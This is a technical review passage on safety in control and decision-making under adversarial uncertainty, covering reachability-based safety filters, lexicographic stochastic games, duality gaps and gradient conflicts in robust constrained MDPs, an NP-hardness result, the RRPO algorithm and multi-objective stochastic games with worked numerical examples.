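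The guarantee also depends on the bounds for the disturbance. Bounds that are too wide shrink the safe set and leave the controller little room to act, but if they are too narrow, the guarantee may not hold. Fisac and colleagues estimated the bounds from the quadrotor's own flight data and had the filter step in early when new measurements didn't fit them. When they turned on a fan that hadn't been part of earlier flights, the quadrotor backed away from the disturbed air. Without the check, the fan could drive the quadrotor into the ground.

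They also prove that the bounds needn't be right everywhere. If the bounds hold at every state where V equals some nonnegative level, the safest policy keeps V from falling below that level. An unexpectedly steep slope is therefore harmless if the car meets it only where V is above that level.

### Planning with the edge in view

A filter can waste performance because it overrides the performance controller late. With a filter, a robot that heads straight for a goal behind a barrier will stop at the barrier, whereas a planner that accounted for the restriction from the start would have routed it around. Wang, Dhande and Bansal (2024), in *Cooptimizing Safety and Performance with a Control-Constrained Formulation*, call filtered behaviour myopic for this reason.

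Their alternative also starts from the safety value function. It allows every control inside the safe set, but at the edge it allows only those that keep the safety value from falling. They then find the lowest-cost behaviour under this restriction, so the cost calculated for each state includes any detours needed later to stay safe. They prove that the restricted problem has the same optimal cost as the original problem, in which the state must never be unsafe.

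In the test, a simulated boat had two seconds to get as close as possible to a goal while avoiding two obstacles and the edges of a rectangular arena. The current in mid-channel ran at twice the boat's top speed, so a boat that drifted too close to an obstacle couldn't back away. Each method started from 100 positions chosen at random in the same way.

| Method | Safe runs | Average extra cost | Computing in advance |
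|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues' method | 100% | – | 21 minutes |
| Constrained problem solved with an extra variable | 96% | 4.5% | 390 minutes |
| Sampling planner with a penalty for obstacles | 19% | 15.0% | none |
| The same planner with a safety filter | 100% | 23.2% | 3 seconds |
| Planner that looks a short way ahead | 11% | 2.1% | none |

The filter made a dangerous planner perfectly safe, but the average cost was 23.2% higher than with Wang and colleagues' method. They attribute most of the gap to the sampling planner, which finds routes that are only locally good, so a filter around a better planner might add much less cost. The short-sighted planner's low extra cost means little, because the reported percentages are consistent with a comparison of only its 11 safe runs.

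More importantly for games, the model has no disturbance. The current is known exactly, so this is a control problem with a hard constraint, and the results can't show how much performance the method would keep against an opponent.

The method is also hard to scale. It computes V on a grid, here with 70 points in each of two dimensions, or 4,900 points in total. At the same resolution, six dimensions would need about 118 billion. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Robust Policies via Interpretable Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability-Guided Disturbances*, put the practical limit at six dimensions. For a 12-dimensional quadrotor, they solved the game for only some of the dimensions, used the value function to find the worst disturbance in each state, and applied that disturbance while training a program on the full task.

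The follow-up *Cooptimizing Safety and Performance Using Safety Value-Constrained Model Predictive Control* (Wang, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) studies a robot arm whose state has 14 dimensions. The arm plans a short way ahead, carries out the first few moves and plans again. Each plan must end inside the safe set, where a safe continuation exists, so the arm can always extend its old plan if it finds nothing better. In simulations and on a real arm, this method kept to the constraints better than ordinary short-horizon planning or a filter, with competitive task performance. The proof requires an exact safety value, but the arm used a neural network's approximation with a small buffer. This model has no disturbance either.

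Another way to answer the objection is to keep the filter but account for it in planning. *Safety with Agency* (2025) describes filter-aware planning, in which the robot predicts when the filter will intervene and chooses its route accordingly.

### When the opponent can attack cost and safety

*DualGuard MPPI* (2025) states the full problem as minimising a cost while staying out of the failure states even under the worst disturbance. Lee and Tomlin give equations for games of this kind, in which one player minimises a cost while respecting a constraint on the state, and the other wins by raising the cost or forcing a violation. In one of their examples, an operator wants to keep the highest water level in a pond as low as possible under the worst possible rainfall, while keeping that pond and a connected one within limits. In another, a driver wants to get as close as possible to a new lane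 at some moment, while other cars get in the way.

The difficulty is that the cost is infinite wherever the controller can't guarantee the constraint. It jumps at the edge of the safe set, and an equation built on rates of change can't handle the jump. Lee and Tomlin add a variable z, which works like a budget, and merge the two goals into one number:

payoff = max{ worst violation of the constraint, cost − z }

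The controller minimises this payoff. If the value of the game is zero or less, the controller can satisfy the constraint and keep the cost within z, whatever the opponent does. The best guaranteed cost is the smallest z for which that is true. If no z is large enough, the state is unsafe. As the game goes on, z decreases by the cost incurred so far. The resulting equation has the same form as the safety equation, with an extra term for exceeding z.

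This approach sets no exchange rate between performance and safety, because a violation makes the payoff positive however large the budget is. However, it adds a dimension to the grid. The second method in the boat test used the same approach without an opponent and took 390 minutes to compute, compared with 21 minutes for the rival method. For one starting position, tripling the number of grid points for z cut the boat's cost from 3.62 to 3.52, close to the rival method's 3.51.

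Solving a separate game for each goal and combining the answers would take less computation, but the result can be too pessimistic. Hirsch and colleagues give an example in which a point starts at −2 and moves along a line for four seconds. The controller can push it to the right at a speed of up to 1, and the disturbance can push it either way at up to 1. The controller succeeds if the point enters the stretch between −1 and 1 at any time, or if it finishes to the left of 1.

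The disturbance can prevent the first by always pushing left and the second by always pushing right. But it can't prevent both, because a point that ends beyond 1 has passed through the stretch. Security levels have the same flaw when they combine two worst cases that occur in different columns.

*Barrier States Embedded Iterative Dynamic Game for Robust and Safe Trajectory Optimization* (Almubarak, Theodorou and Sadegh, 2021) measured how planning against an opponent affects performance. Its planner adds a quantity that grows without limit as the system nears the edge of the allowed region, and tries to keep that quantity small as part of the task. The paper compared a version that plans against a hostile disturbance with one that ignores disturbances, using 1,000 simulations for each setting. A pendulum with errors in its model had to swing upright without exceeding a speed limit, and a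 quadrotor had to fly past obstacles in gusty wind.

| Setting | Stayed safe: with opponent / without | Reached the target | Reached it safely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum, moderate errors | 98.8% / 79.4% | 86.7% / 95.6% | 86.4% / 75.5% |
| Pendulum, large errors | 81.7% / 59.5% | 71.0% / 79.7% | 66.3% / 48.9% |
| Quadrotor, moderate wind | 98.6% / 90.8% | 98.1% / 99.4% | 96.7% / 90.3% |
| Quadrotor, strong wind | 94.3% / 83.3% | 86.5% / 90.4% | 81.6% / 75.2% |

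Planning for an opponent made both machines less likely to reach the target, but more likely to reach it safely. Many of the arrivals that the cautious planner gave up were probably unsafe, so the loss of useful performance was smaller than it appears in the second column of results. Neither version was always safe. The simulated errors and gusts followed normal distributions, which have no upper bound, and a worst-case plan covers only bounded disturbances.

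### Safety first when outcomes are a matter of chance

In a safe set, the controller can be certain of avoiding failure, but in many systems it can only make failure more or less likely. Chatterjee, Katoen and colleagues (2020), in *Stochastic Games with Lexicographic Reachability-Safety Objectives*, study strict priority in this setting. Two players take turns in a game with finitely many states, and each action leads to the next state with known probabilities. The first player has a ranked list of objectives, each of which is to reach a set of states or to avoid one forever. The ranking is lexicographic, which means the player compares strategies by the guaranteed probability of achieving the first objective and considers the second only to break ties.

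The basic algorithm is simple:

1. Solve the game for the first objective alone.
2. Delete every action, for either player, that is not optimal for it.
3. Solve what is left for the next objective, and repeat.

This works unchanged when safety comes first, because a player who never takes an action that lowers its chance of staying safe ends up as safe as possible. It can fail when the first goal is to reach a target. Suppose a rescue robot's first goal is to reach a person and its second is to avoid damage. If the person's chances don't get worse with time, waiting one more turn doesn't lower the robot's chance of reaching them, so step 2 keeps "wait" as an optimal action. Waiting for ever is the best way to avoid damage, so step 3 selects it and the robot never sets off.

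Chatterjee and colleagues fix this by requiring the robot to continue until it either reaches the person or no longer can. They score each of those end states by the probability of avoiding damage from there on, and choose among the remaining actions by expected score.

The best strategies never need to randomize, unlike the best policies under a limit on average harm, but they may need memory. Suppose a player wants to visit A above all and B if possible, but the opponent can trap it at A. The player should go to B first, come back, and then take the road to A, so it has to remember whether it has already visited B when it chooses a road at the junction. With n objectives, it is enough to remember which ones the player has already met or violated. This takes n bits, since there are at most 2ⁿ − 1 situations to distinguish.

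With a strict ranking, these games also have a definite value, and it doesn't matter which player commits to a strategy first. Games with vector payoffs usually lack this property, and without a ranking, even games with several targets to reach can lack it.

For a fixed number of objectives, deciding whether the player can guarantee a given list of probabilities is in NP ∩ coNP. Whether the answer is yes or no, it has a short proof that a computer can check quickly, though finding the proof may be slow. No better bound was known at the time even for a single objective, so ranking a few goals adds little difficulty in theory. If the number of objectives can grow, the problem is PSPACE-hard, meaning it is at least as hard as any problem a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, and the known algorithms may take exponentially long.

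The added running time was modest. Solving a game with 1.4 million states and three objectives took 281 seconds, compared with 172 seconds for solving the three objectives separately.

### What a tiny gain in safety can cost

In some games in the same experiments, giving the first objective strict priority left the second almost no influence. In a model of a self-driving car, the first objective was to avoid an accident and the second was to reach the destination. The average number of actions available in each state fell from 1.56 to 1.07 after the algorithm deleted every action that wasn't optimal for safety, so at most about 7% of the states still offered a choice. In the largest rescue game, where saving the person came first, the average fell from 2.52 to 1.01. In a dice game it hardly changed. These counts don't measure lost performance, since the safest action may also be the fastest.

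The algorithm deletes an action whether it raises the chance of an accident by one in a million or makes an accident certain. In the two-by-two game of delays and harms, a controller that puts harm first always plays row 2, even though accepting a third of a unit of harm would cut the guaranteed delay by an hour. It would still play row 2 if that row could lead to a delay of 3,000 hours instead of three.

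Chatterjee and colleagues suggest ranking collisions above performance for self-driving cars. Taken literally, this would keep most cars parked, because every trip carries some risk of a collision and a parked car carries almost none. Few people who say that safety comes first intend this. A designer can soften the ranking by treating probabilities within some tolerance as equal, but choosing the tolerance means deciding how much risk to accept for better performance. *A Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Framework with Soft Constraints for Safety-Critical Systems* (2025) instead uses games with both hard and soft constraints, so a designer can reserve strict priority for the failures that warrant it.

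Safe sets largely avoid this problem because they classify each state as either safe or unsafe. A car with a guaranteed margin of one metre counts as safe, and so does one with 100 metres, so the choice between them depends on performance. This works better for failures with a clear boundary, such as collisions, than for harms that vary in degree.

Engineers still face the trade-off when they set the bounds on the disturbance. Guarding against a slope that removes 3 m/s² of braking instead of 2 adds 16.7 m to the distance a car needs to stop from 20 m/s, and an engineer has to judge whether the extra protection justifies slower traffic. If the engineer gave protection absolute priority here too, they would keep widening the bound until it equaled the full deceleration of the brakes, and the car could never move.

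## Why a penalty may fail to enforce a limit in a hostile environment

When the probability of every transition is known, a penalty on harm can replace a limit on average harm without loss. Designers seldom know these probabilities that well, because motors wear out, enemies change their patrols, and old estimates become inaccurate. If the limit must hold for every set of probabilities that might be true, a penalty can lead to the wrong policy, and the right one can be very hard to find by any method.

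### Odds that an opponent can choose

In a robust MDP, the designer knows only that the transition probabilities lie in some uncertainty set, and judges each policy by its worst total over that set, as if an opponent chose the probabilities after seeing the policy. The set may be a short list of candidate environments, or everything within some distance of a best estimate. Grand-Clément (*Robust Markov Decision Processes*, 2026) treats these problems as two-player games, which he finds especially useful for building counterexamples.

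The shape of the set largely decides whether anyone can compute with it. If the set can have any shape, then even finding the worst case of one given policy is NP-hard, as Kitamura, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) recall in *Revisiting Subgradient Dominance in Robust MDPs*. Most researchers therefore assume rectangularity, which means that the opponent's choice in one place doesn't restrict its choices elsewhere. The assumption comes in several versions:

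- In an sa-rectangular set, the opponent picks the odds separately for every pair of state and action.
- In an s-rectangular set, it picks separately for every state, but the odds for all the actions in that state come as a package.
- In an r-rectangular set, the odds everywhere are known blends of a few ingredients, and the opponent picks each ingredient separately.

Dynamic programming can find the worst case with any of these by computing the value of each state from the values of the states that can follow it.

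A small example from Kitamura and colleagues shows how much the version matters. A courier at a depot has two exits, and each leads either back to the depot or into a trap that costs one unit an hour for ever. Each hour counts half as much as the one before. In the s-rectangular version, the opponent must choose one exit to have the trap, and a courier who tosses a coin every hour has an expected total cost of 2/3. In the sa-rectangular version, the opponent sets the odds for each exit separately, so it can put a trap behind both and raise the cost to 1.

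Grand-Clément connects sa-rectangular sets with games in which the players take turns, so that one sees the other's move, and s-rectangular sets with games in which they move at the same time. The sa-rectangular assumption is more convenient, but it can make a policy needlessly cautious. For example, it lets the opponent freeze just the roads that the car takes and leave the others clear, although ice on one road usually means ice on the next.

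### One policy, two worst environments

A robust constrained MDP adds limits to this model. Let V₀ be the expected total reward and V₁ the expected total of something protective that has to reach a level d. The controller looks for the policy π that solves:

maximise [min over P of V₀(π, P)]

subject to [min over P of V₁(π, P)] ≥ d

Here P ranges over the environments in the uncertainty set. A cap on harm has the same form with the signs reversed.

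The formula contains two separate minima, so the environment that gives the worst reward may differ from the one that gives the worst safety. Security levels in a one-shot game combine worst cases in the same way.

*Near-Optimal Policy Identification in Robust Constrained Markov Decision Processes via Epigraph Form* (Kitamura, Kozuno and colleagues, 2024) explains why the proof that the duality gap is zero fails when the worst environment for reward differs from the worst environment for harm. The proof needs the reward and the harm to come from the same occupancy measure, but here the same policy has two, one for the reward and one for the harm.

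The other standard tools also fail when a problem has both limits and uncertain odds. Dynamic programming handles uncertain odds, but it fails with limits because the best way to continue from a state can depend on how much of the allowance the policy uses elsewhere. Linear programming over occupancy measures works with limits when the odds are known, but uncertain odds make the robust problem non-convex in those measures.

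### An inspector who may not come

*Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* gives a two-state example in which the gap can be calculated by hand. The two states can represent a machine that is running and one that has stopped for inspection.

Suppose a machine produces one unit an hour while it runs. Each hour, the operator either leaves it alone or calls an inspector, who comes with a probability somewhere between 0.25 and 0.75. If the inspector doesn't come, the machine keeps running. An inspection stops production for an hour, and then the machine runs again. Each hour counts half as much as the one before, for both output and inspections. The owner requires an expected total of at least 0.1 inspections, weighted this way.

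If the operator calls with probability x in every running hour, and the inspector answers a call with probability q, the totals are:

output = 4 / (2 + xq)

inspections = 2xq / (2 + xq)

They always add up to 2, because the machine spends every hour either running or under inspection.

If the owner knows that q is 0.5, the operator needs to call with probability 4/19, or about 21% of the time. The output is then 1.9.

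If q is unknown, the requirement is hardest to meet when the inspector rarely comes. At q = 0.25, the operator has to call with probability 8/19 (about 42%). But output is lowest when the inspector comes often, and at q = 0.75 the same policy produces only 19/11 (about 1.73). The owner is therefore guaranteed an output of at least 1.73 and at least 0.1 inspections.

Those two figures never occur together. When the output is 1.73, the machine gets 0.27 inspections, and when it gets only 0.1 inspections, the output is 1.9. An owner who cares about inspections might not mind the first environment, but the robust formulation counts all of the lost output and none of the extra inspections.

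### What a price does to the inspection problem

The penalty formulation replaces the requirement with a price λ:

penalised total = worst output + λ × (worst inspections − 0.1)

| Price | Never call | Call with probability 8/19 | Always call |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00 | 1.73 | 1.45 |
| 1 | 1.90 | 1.73 | 1.58 |
| 27/11 | 1.75 | 1.73 | 1.75 |
| 4 | 1.60 | 1.73 | 1.94 |

At every penalty weight, one of the two extreme policies has the highest total. This highest total is smallest at a weight of 27/11, where it equals 193/110. The best policy that meets the requirement guarantees 19/11, or 190/110, so the duality gap is 3/110, or about 0.027.

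The gap is under 2% of the output, which an owner might accept. The middle column is more worrying because the right policy, calling with probability 8/19, is not the best policy at any price. If the owner knew that q was 0.5, a price of 1 would make every policy worth 1.9, so the right one would at least tie for best. Here, at the critical price, it is worth less than either never calling or always calling. A program that maximises the penalised total therefore either never calls, which violates the requirement, or always calls, which cuts the guaranteed output to 1.45.

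A different kind of policy does reach 193/110. Before the machine starts, the operator tosses a weighted coin. With probability 0.45 the operator always calls, and otherwise never calls. Always calling guarantees 2/9 of an inspection and an output of 16/11, so on average:

guaranteed inspections = 0.45 × 2/9 = 0.1

guaranteed output = 0.55 × 2 + 0.45 × 16/11 = 193/110

In a known environment, the operator could get the same averages without the coin by calling at a suitable rate every hour. The zero-gap proof relies on this kind of replacement. But the suitable rate depends on the environment. It is 42% if the inspector seldom comes (q = 0.25) and 37% if the inspector often comes (q = 0.75), and the operator doesn't know which is true.

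Zhang, Panaganti and colleagues proved in 2024 that the gap closes if the controller may choose at random among fixed plans at the start. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization* objects that this changes the problem, since the usual definition lets a policy randomise at each step. The better definition probably depends on how many machines the owner has. A firm with a thousand such machines can put 450 of them on the "always call" plan and collect the extra output, but a hospital with one ventilator would be accepting a 55% chance that nobody ever inspects it.

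Widening the range of possible odds increases the gap, but it does more damage to the guarantee itself:

| Chance that the inspector comes | Calls needed | Guaranteed output | Lowest penalised bound | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 21% | 1.900 | 1.900 | 0 |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 26% | 1.854 | 1.862 | 0.008 |
| 0.25 to 0.75 | 42% | 1.727 | 1.755 | 0.027 |
| 0.15 to 0.85 | 70% | 1.541 | 1.573 | 0.032 |

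In the third row, not knowing the odds lowers the owner's guaranteed output by 0.173, more than six times the gap. If the probability that the inspector comes could be below 2/19 (about 0.105), no policy would meet the requirement.

The paper prints different numbers, and they are wrong. It sets the requirement at 1 and reports a gap of 21/22. But even an operator who always calls can guarantee only 2/9 of an inspection, so no policy meets that requirement, and the paper's formula for the probability of calling gives 8. The gap also has the wrong sign. By weak duality, the penalised value is never smaller than the constrained value, so subtracting it from the constrained value, as the paper does, cannot give a positive number. With a requirement of 0.1, the same formulas give −3/110, which has the right sign, so the paper's main conclusion that a gap can exist still holds.

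### Small steps that cancel out

Even with the right penalty weight, the program has to find the best policy for that weight. In large problems it usually does so by policy gradient, the same small-step training used with weighted sums. Policy gradient can fail to find that policy even when the duality gap is zero.

In the inspection problem with a penalty weight of 2.9, always calling scores 1.81 and never calling scores 1.71, but a program that starts by never calling can get stuck there. Suppose it tries one call in every hundred hours. Guaranteed output falls by about 0.0075 in the environment where the inspector often comes. Guaranteed inspections rise by about 0.0025 in the environment where the inspector seldom comes, which adds only 0.00725 to the score. The change lowers the score slightly overall, so the program goes back to never calling.

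Kitamura and colleagues call this a gradient conflict. They prove that it can occur at any discount factor, even with only two possible environments. In their example, the objective is worst in one environment and the constraint is worst in the other. One action improves the objective and harms the constraint by almost the same amount, so the program stops at a policy that is worse than the best one by at least 3γ/16 of the largest total that either cost can reach, or about 17% for γ = 0.9.

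### Aiming at a target instead of paying a price

Their remedy was to drop the price and use the epigraph form, a standard device in optimisation. In the language of the inspection problem, the owner names a target y for the output and asks whether any policy can reach it while meeting the requirement. The program answers by looking for the policy that makes the smaller of these two margins as large as possible:

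margin = min{ worst output − y, worst inspections − 0.1 }

The target works like Lee and Tomlin's budget, and is achievable if the best margin is zero or more. Repeatedly halving the range of possible targets quickly closes in on the best one.

With a target of 1.8, the operator's best compromise is to call about a third of the time, but both margins are then about −0.02, so the target is too high. With a target of 1.7, both margins can be positive. The search converges to a target of 19/11, where both margins are exactly zero and the operator calls with probability 8/19. So in this problem the epigraph form finds the policy that no penalty weight could single out.

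It also seemed to resolve the conflict between gradients. The program improves only the goal with the smaller margin, so it never adds a gradient for output to a gradient for inspections. Kitamura and colleagues offered a proof that this search cannot get stuck at a poor policy, and that it finds a nearly optimal one in a number of evaluations that grows as 1/ε⁴, where ε is the permitted error. This would have been the first such guarantee for robust constrained MDPs.

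An erratum at the head of the paper now withdraws that result. The proof assumed that if several directions each allow some improvement, any average of them does too. The erratum gives a counterexample with two numbers, −1 and 1. Each is a slope that a program could follow downhill, but their average is 0, which gives the program no direction to follow. In the control problem, this happens when two environments tie for the worst and each requires a different change to the policy, so environments can conflict even though reward and harm no longer do.

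Qiuhao Wang, Chin Pang Ho and Marek Petrik published a similar proof for robust MDPs in 2023. The 2024 paper pointed out a serious error in that proof and offered a more rigorous argument, which also contained an error.

### A trap without any limits

In 2026, Kitamura and colleagues showed that neither proof can be repaired in general, because the claim is false. Their counterexample has three states, two actions, two possible environments and no constraint. Always taking the first action has a worst-case cost of 0.1. Always taking the second has a worst-case cost of 0.505, yet every small change to that policy raises it.

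Two of the states are ordinary and the third is costly. In each environment, the second action leads to the costly state from one of the ordinary states, but which one depends on the environment. The first action avoids the costly state but may move the controller to the other ordinary state. A controller that switches completely to the first action is therefore safe, but one that switches only slightly, in one state, risks moving to the state where the second action leads to the costly one. An algorithm that starts at the bad policy and takes small enough steps never gets away from it.

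The 2026 paper also identifies cases in which small steps do work:

- For each policy, only one set of transition odds is the worst. This covers problems in which only the costs are uncertain. It also covers problems in which the designer charges the opponent for straying from the best estimate, if the charge is steep enough to leave it a single best choice.
- For each policy, one of the worst environments makes every action look at least as bad as the others do. This covers sa-rectangular and r-rectangular sets when there is a single cost.

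It is not known whether s-rectangular sets are free of traps, although dynamic programming can solve problems with such sets anyway. The guarantee also has limited practical value, because its bound on the number of steps contains the factor 1/(1 − γ)¹⁸, which is 10¹⁸ when γ = 0.9. The algorithm may take far fewer steps in practice.

### Why no fast method can always find the policy

A cleverer search is unlikely to avoid the traps efficiently in every case. The same 2026 paper proves that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can find a nearly optimal policy in every robust constrained MDP, even when the uncertainty set is finite and sa-rectangular. Under the same assumption, no such algorithm can determine in every case whether some policy meets all the limits.

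The proof turns a famous logic problem, 3-SAT, into a control problem. A 3-SAT formula is a list of clauses, each with three alternatives, such as "A is true, or B is false, or C is true". The question is whether some assignment of true and false satisfies every clause. The control problem has a state for each clause and a state for each variable, and it runs as follows:

1. The opponent sends the controller from the start to one of the clauses.
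2. The controller picks one of the three variables in that clause and moves to the variable's state.
3. There, it answers "true" or "false".

The variable's state does not record which clause the controller came from, so the controller's policy must give the same answer for every clause. Each clause has its own limit, which the controller respects only if its answers satisfy that clause. A policy that meets all the limits therefore exists exactly when the formula has a solution, so a fast test for whether such a policy exists would also quickly determine whether the formula has a solution.

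If the formula has no solution, every policy, even one that answers at random, breaks some limit by at least γ²/(2(2 − γ)). For γ = 0.9 that is about 0.37, where totals can reach 10. So accepting a small violation doesn't make the problem easy, though accepting a large one might.

This hardness result is a more serious obstacle than the duality gap. In these problems, a program can quickly calculate the worst case of any given policy and which small change would improve it, so the difficulty lies entirely in choosing among policies. But the result concerns the hardest cases, and its proof needs as many limits as the formula has clauses. It doesn't show that a problem with one or two safety limits is hard, and many engineering problems have no more than that.

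### A method that repairs one limit at a time

*Rectified Robust Policy Optimization* responds to the gap with an algorithm that uses no prices. RRPO, as its authors call it, adapts an older method named CRPO, which improves the reward while all the limits hold and otherwise repairs a broken one. RRPO uses worst-case values throughout and remembers the best acceptable policy it has found. In each round, it estimates the policy's worst-case reward and the worst-case value for each limit, then does one of three things:

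- If the policy breaks a limit by more than a tolerance δ, the algorithm improves the value for that limit and ignores everything else.
- If the limits hold but the reward is more than δ below the current target, it improves the reward.
- If the policy passes both tests, it saves the policy and makes its reward the new target.

To improve a value, the algorithm multiplies each action's probability by a factor that grows exponentially with the action's estimated worst-case value, then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1.

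If the printed steps are followed literally, a policy that passes both tests gives the algorithm a new target but doesn't change, so it passes again in the next round and the procedure stops improving. A working version presumably keeps pushing the reward up, as CRPO does. In the inspection problem, it would hover around the right policy, calling more often whenever inspections fell short and less often whenever they didn't.

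After T rounds, the guaranteed reward is within O(1/√T) + O(c) of the best possible, and the policy violates any limit by at most an amount of the same form. Here c is the diameter of the uncertainty set, meaning the largest difference between any two of its environments in the outcome odds for the same action. More computing shrinks only the first term. An earlier version of the paper omitted the second term because it relied on a bound that fails for negative numbers. The authors corrected the theorem after a discussion on the public review site OpenReview exposed the mistake.

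The remaining error can be large. The proof requires a tolerance above 2ℓc/(1 − γ)², where ℓ measures how strongly the odds affect the time spent in each state. In the inspection problem c is 0.5, so if ℓ is 1, the tolerance must exceed 4. Output and inspections together never exceed 2, so the theorem holds even if the operator never calls. At the discount factor of 0.99 used in the experiments, with ℓ still 1, a difference of one percentage point in the odds (c = 0.01) requires a tolerance above 200, twice the largest total possible when rewards lie between 0 and 1.

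That is also why the guarantee doesn't contradict the hardness result. In the 3-SAT construction, the opponent can send the controller to completely different clauses, so c is 1, its largest possible value. RRPO's permitted error is then far greater than 0.37, the error within which the problem is hard to solve. The guarantee is useful when c is very small, but the designer is then already fairly sure of the odds.

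The experiments are more encouraging than the theorem. In the first, a program had to cross a grid of four rows and six columns while avoiding blocked squares and the outer edge, with expected collisions kept below 0.2. It trained on firm ground and was then tested on slippery ground, where moves sometimes didn't go as intended. CRPO learned the shortest path, which is risky on slippery ground, while RRPO learned a longer path that stays safe.

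The second test was Mountain Car, a standard exercise in which a weak car has to rock back and forth to climb out of a valley. The researchers added a speed limit and, for the worst case, made gravity 20% stronger. Both methods reached the goal under normal gravity. Under strong gravity, RRPO broke the speed limit much less.

Both tests, though, compared RRPO with a method that ignored uncertainty. They show that planning for bad conditions helps, but a robust method with a penalty might have done just as well. Only a third experiment compares RRPO with such a method. A simulated running robot had to go as fast as possible within an energy limit, and RRPO scored higher than the robust method with a penalty. A robust method with no energy limit was faster than either, but used too much energy. This is weak evidence for preferring RRPO, because it comes from one robot and doesn't show whether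 the penalty method scored lower because of the duality gap, a gradient conflict or poor tuning.

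## Whether the full trade-off can be computed

Setting a weight or a limit gives the planner one policy. A planner who trusts neither method might want to see every available guarantee before choosing. In a one-shot game, where each side moves once, linear programming can compute the full set of security strategies that provide these guarantees. The computation is much harder when play runs through many states and chance also affects the outcome.

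The usual model is a turn-based stochastic game with several objectives and finitely many states, each belonging to the controller, the opponent or chance. The owner of the current state picks the next one, and chance picks with known probabilities. Each state has a list of penalties, one per objective, which add up as play goes on. In *On Stochastic Games with Multiple Objectives* (2013), Chen, Forejt and colleagues ask which lists of limits are achievable, meaning that a single strategy keeps every expected total within its limit whatever the opponent does.

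The edge of the achievable set is therefore the frontier of security levels, extended to many moves.

Most of the results concern stopping games, in which play is certain to end eventually whatever the players do. These include discounted games, because giving each step's costs 90% of the previous step's weight is equivalent to a 10% chance that the game ends before each new step.

### A set of limits at every state

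With one objective, value iteration finds the value of a game by repeatedly recalculating each state's value from the values of its successors. With several objectives, each state has a set of achievable vectors instead of a single number. The calculation starts with the sets for a game that ends immediately. Each iteration then combines the sets of a state's successors, in a way that depends on which player moves, and adds the state's own costs.

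Suppose a state has two successors. The controller can guarantee three hours of delay and one unit of harm from the first, and one hour of delay and three units of harm from the second.

| Who moves | How the two sets combine | Best guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Controller | every mixture of a vector from one set with a vector from the other | all points between (3, 1) and (1, 3) |
| Opponent | only vectors that are in both sets | (3, 3) |
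| Chance, with even odds | the average of a vector from each set | (2, 2) |

If the state itself costs an hour, every first number rises by one.

The same rules show how much the order of moves matters in the two-by-two game of delays and harms. If the opponent sees the row first, the controller can guarantee only (3, 3), by playing row 2. If the controller sees the column first, it can answer column 1 with (0, 0) and column 2 with (1, 3), so it can guarantee (1, 3). If a scout discovers the column half the time and the opponent discovers the row the other half, the chance rule gives (2, 3), which is better than anything the controller can guarantee in a single play when both sides move at once.

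After k rounds, the sets contain exactly what the controller could guarantee if play stopped after k steps. Long games are unlikely in a stopping game, so the sets converge to the true ones. Chen and colleagues give a formula for the number of rounds that ensures a given accuracy. For ten states, two objectives, costs of at most 1 and no probability below one half, it gives about 149,000 rounds for an error of 0.01. If the smallest probability is one tenth, it gives about three trillion. These are worst-case figures, and real problems often need far fewer rounds.

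The sets that value iteration computes can also become complicated even when the true frontier is simple. *Decidability Results for Multi-objective Stochastic Games* (Brenguier and Forejt, 2016) gives a game whose true frontier is a straight line between two corners, but value iteration produces a frontier with n − 1 corners after n rounds.

### Why a strategy may need lotteries and memory

The controller's state in the table shows why lotteries help. Only a coin toss between the two successors guarantees an average of two hours and two units. A controller that has to pick one successor gets either three hours or three units.

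Memory helps when a goal depends on what has already happened. *Stochastic Games with Disjunctions of Multiple Objectives* (Winkler and Weininger, 2021) gives an example with one junction and two places to visit, each of which leads back to the junction. A controller that must visit both places fails if it always takes the same road. It succeeds if it remembers which road it took last and then takes the other. It also succeeds without memory if it chooses a road by coin toss each time it reaches the junction, because it will eventually take both.

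Memory can also replace a lottery. In another of their examples, the controller names one of two exits, and a fair coin decides whether play leaves by that exit or returns to the controller. The first choice determines the exit for half of the probability, the second for a quarter, and so on. A controller that alternates, starting with exit 2, leaves by exit 1 with probability 1/4 + 1/16 + …, which is 1/3. In effect, the choices are the binary digits of this probability, with 1 for exit 1 and 0 for exit 2. If the digits never settle into a repeating pattern, the controller needs unlimited memory.

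Chen and colleagues show that unlimited memory may be necessary even with lotteries. Their game has three exits, and the controller has to leave by each with probability at least 1/3, which means exactly 1/3. Play alternates between two stages, and a fair coin decides whether it ends in the present one:

- In stage A, the controller chooses the probability of exit 1. The rest splits one to three between exits 2 and 3.
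- In stage B, it chooses the probability of exit 2. The rest splits evenly between exits 1 and 3.

If play doesn't end, the opponent may call a check. A check after stage A sends play to exit 1 a third of the time, and the controller splits the remaining probability between the other exits. So the controller passes the check only if exit 1 has received exactly a third of the probability used so far. A check after stage B tests exit 2 in the same way.

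The controller has to choose 1/3 in the first stage A. This gives exit 2 only a sixth of that stage's probability, so the controller must choose 2/3 in stage B to catch up. Exit 1 is then behind, so the next stage A also needs 2/3. The stages after that need 5/6, 5/6, 11/12, 11/12 and so on without end. A controller with finite memory eventually loses track of which stage it is in, and the opponent can call a check when that happens.

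The difficulty comes from demanding exactly 1/3. In a stopping game, a controller that accepts a tiny shortfall can plan for a fixed number of steps and ignore the rest, which takes only finite memory.

### When neither side can force its aim

Suppose a convoy will make one delivery, to either a northern or a southern depot. A fair coin decides whether the controller or the opponent chooses the destination. The controller wants each depot to have at least a 50% chance of receiving the delivery.

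The controller can't guarantee each depot a 50% chance. If it would choose north with probability p, an opponent who always chooses south leaves the northern depot with a chance of p/2, and one who always chooses north leaves the southern depot with (1 − p)/2. The best chances the controller can guarantee therefore add up to only 50%, for example 25% each. But the opponent has no plan that prevents 50% each against a controller that knows its odds. The controller can choose north with the probability that the opponent would choose south, which gives each depot exactly 50%.

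A game like this is undetermined, because the outcome depends on who has to commit first. *Playing Stochastic Games Precisely* (2012) showed that this can happen when one player aims for an exact expected value. Chen and colleagues extend this to games with two objectives, since hitting a value exactly means getting both at least and at most that value. Games are determined when the player maximises a single total or ranks reachability and safety goals in strict order.

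Winkler and Weininger suggest that the more favourable order is sometimes realistic. In a model of a heated house, the opponent decides which doors are open, and they argue that door sensors would justify assuming that the controller knows the opponent's strategy. Sensors don't seem to be enough, because they show only which doors are open now. In the more favourable order, the controller must know the rule by which the doors will open and close for the rest of the game.

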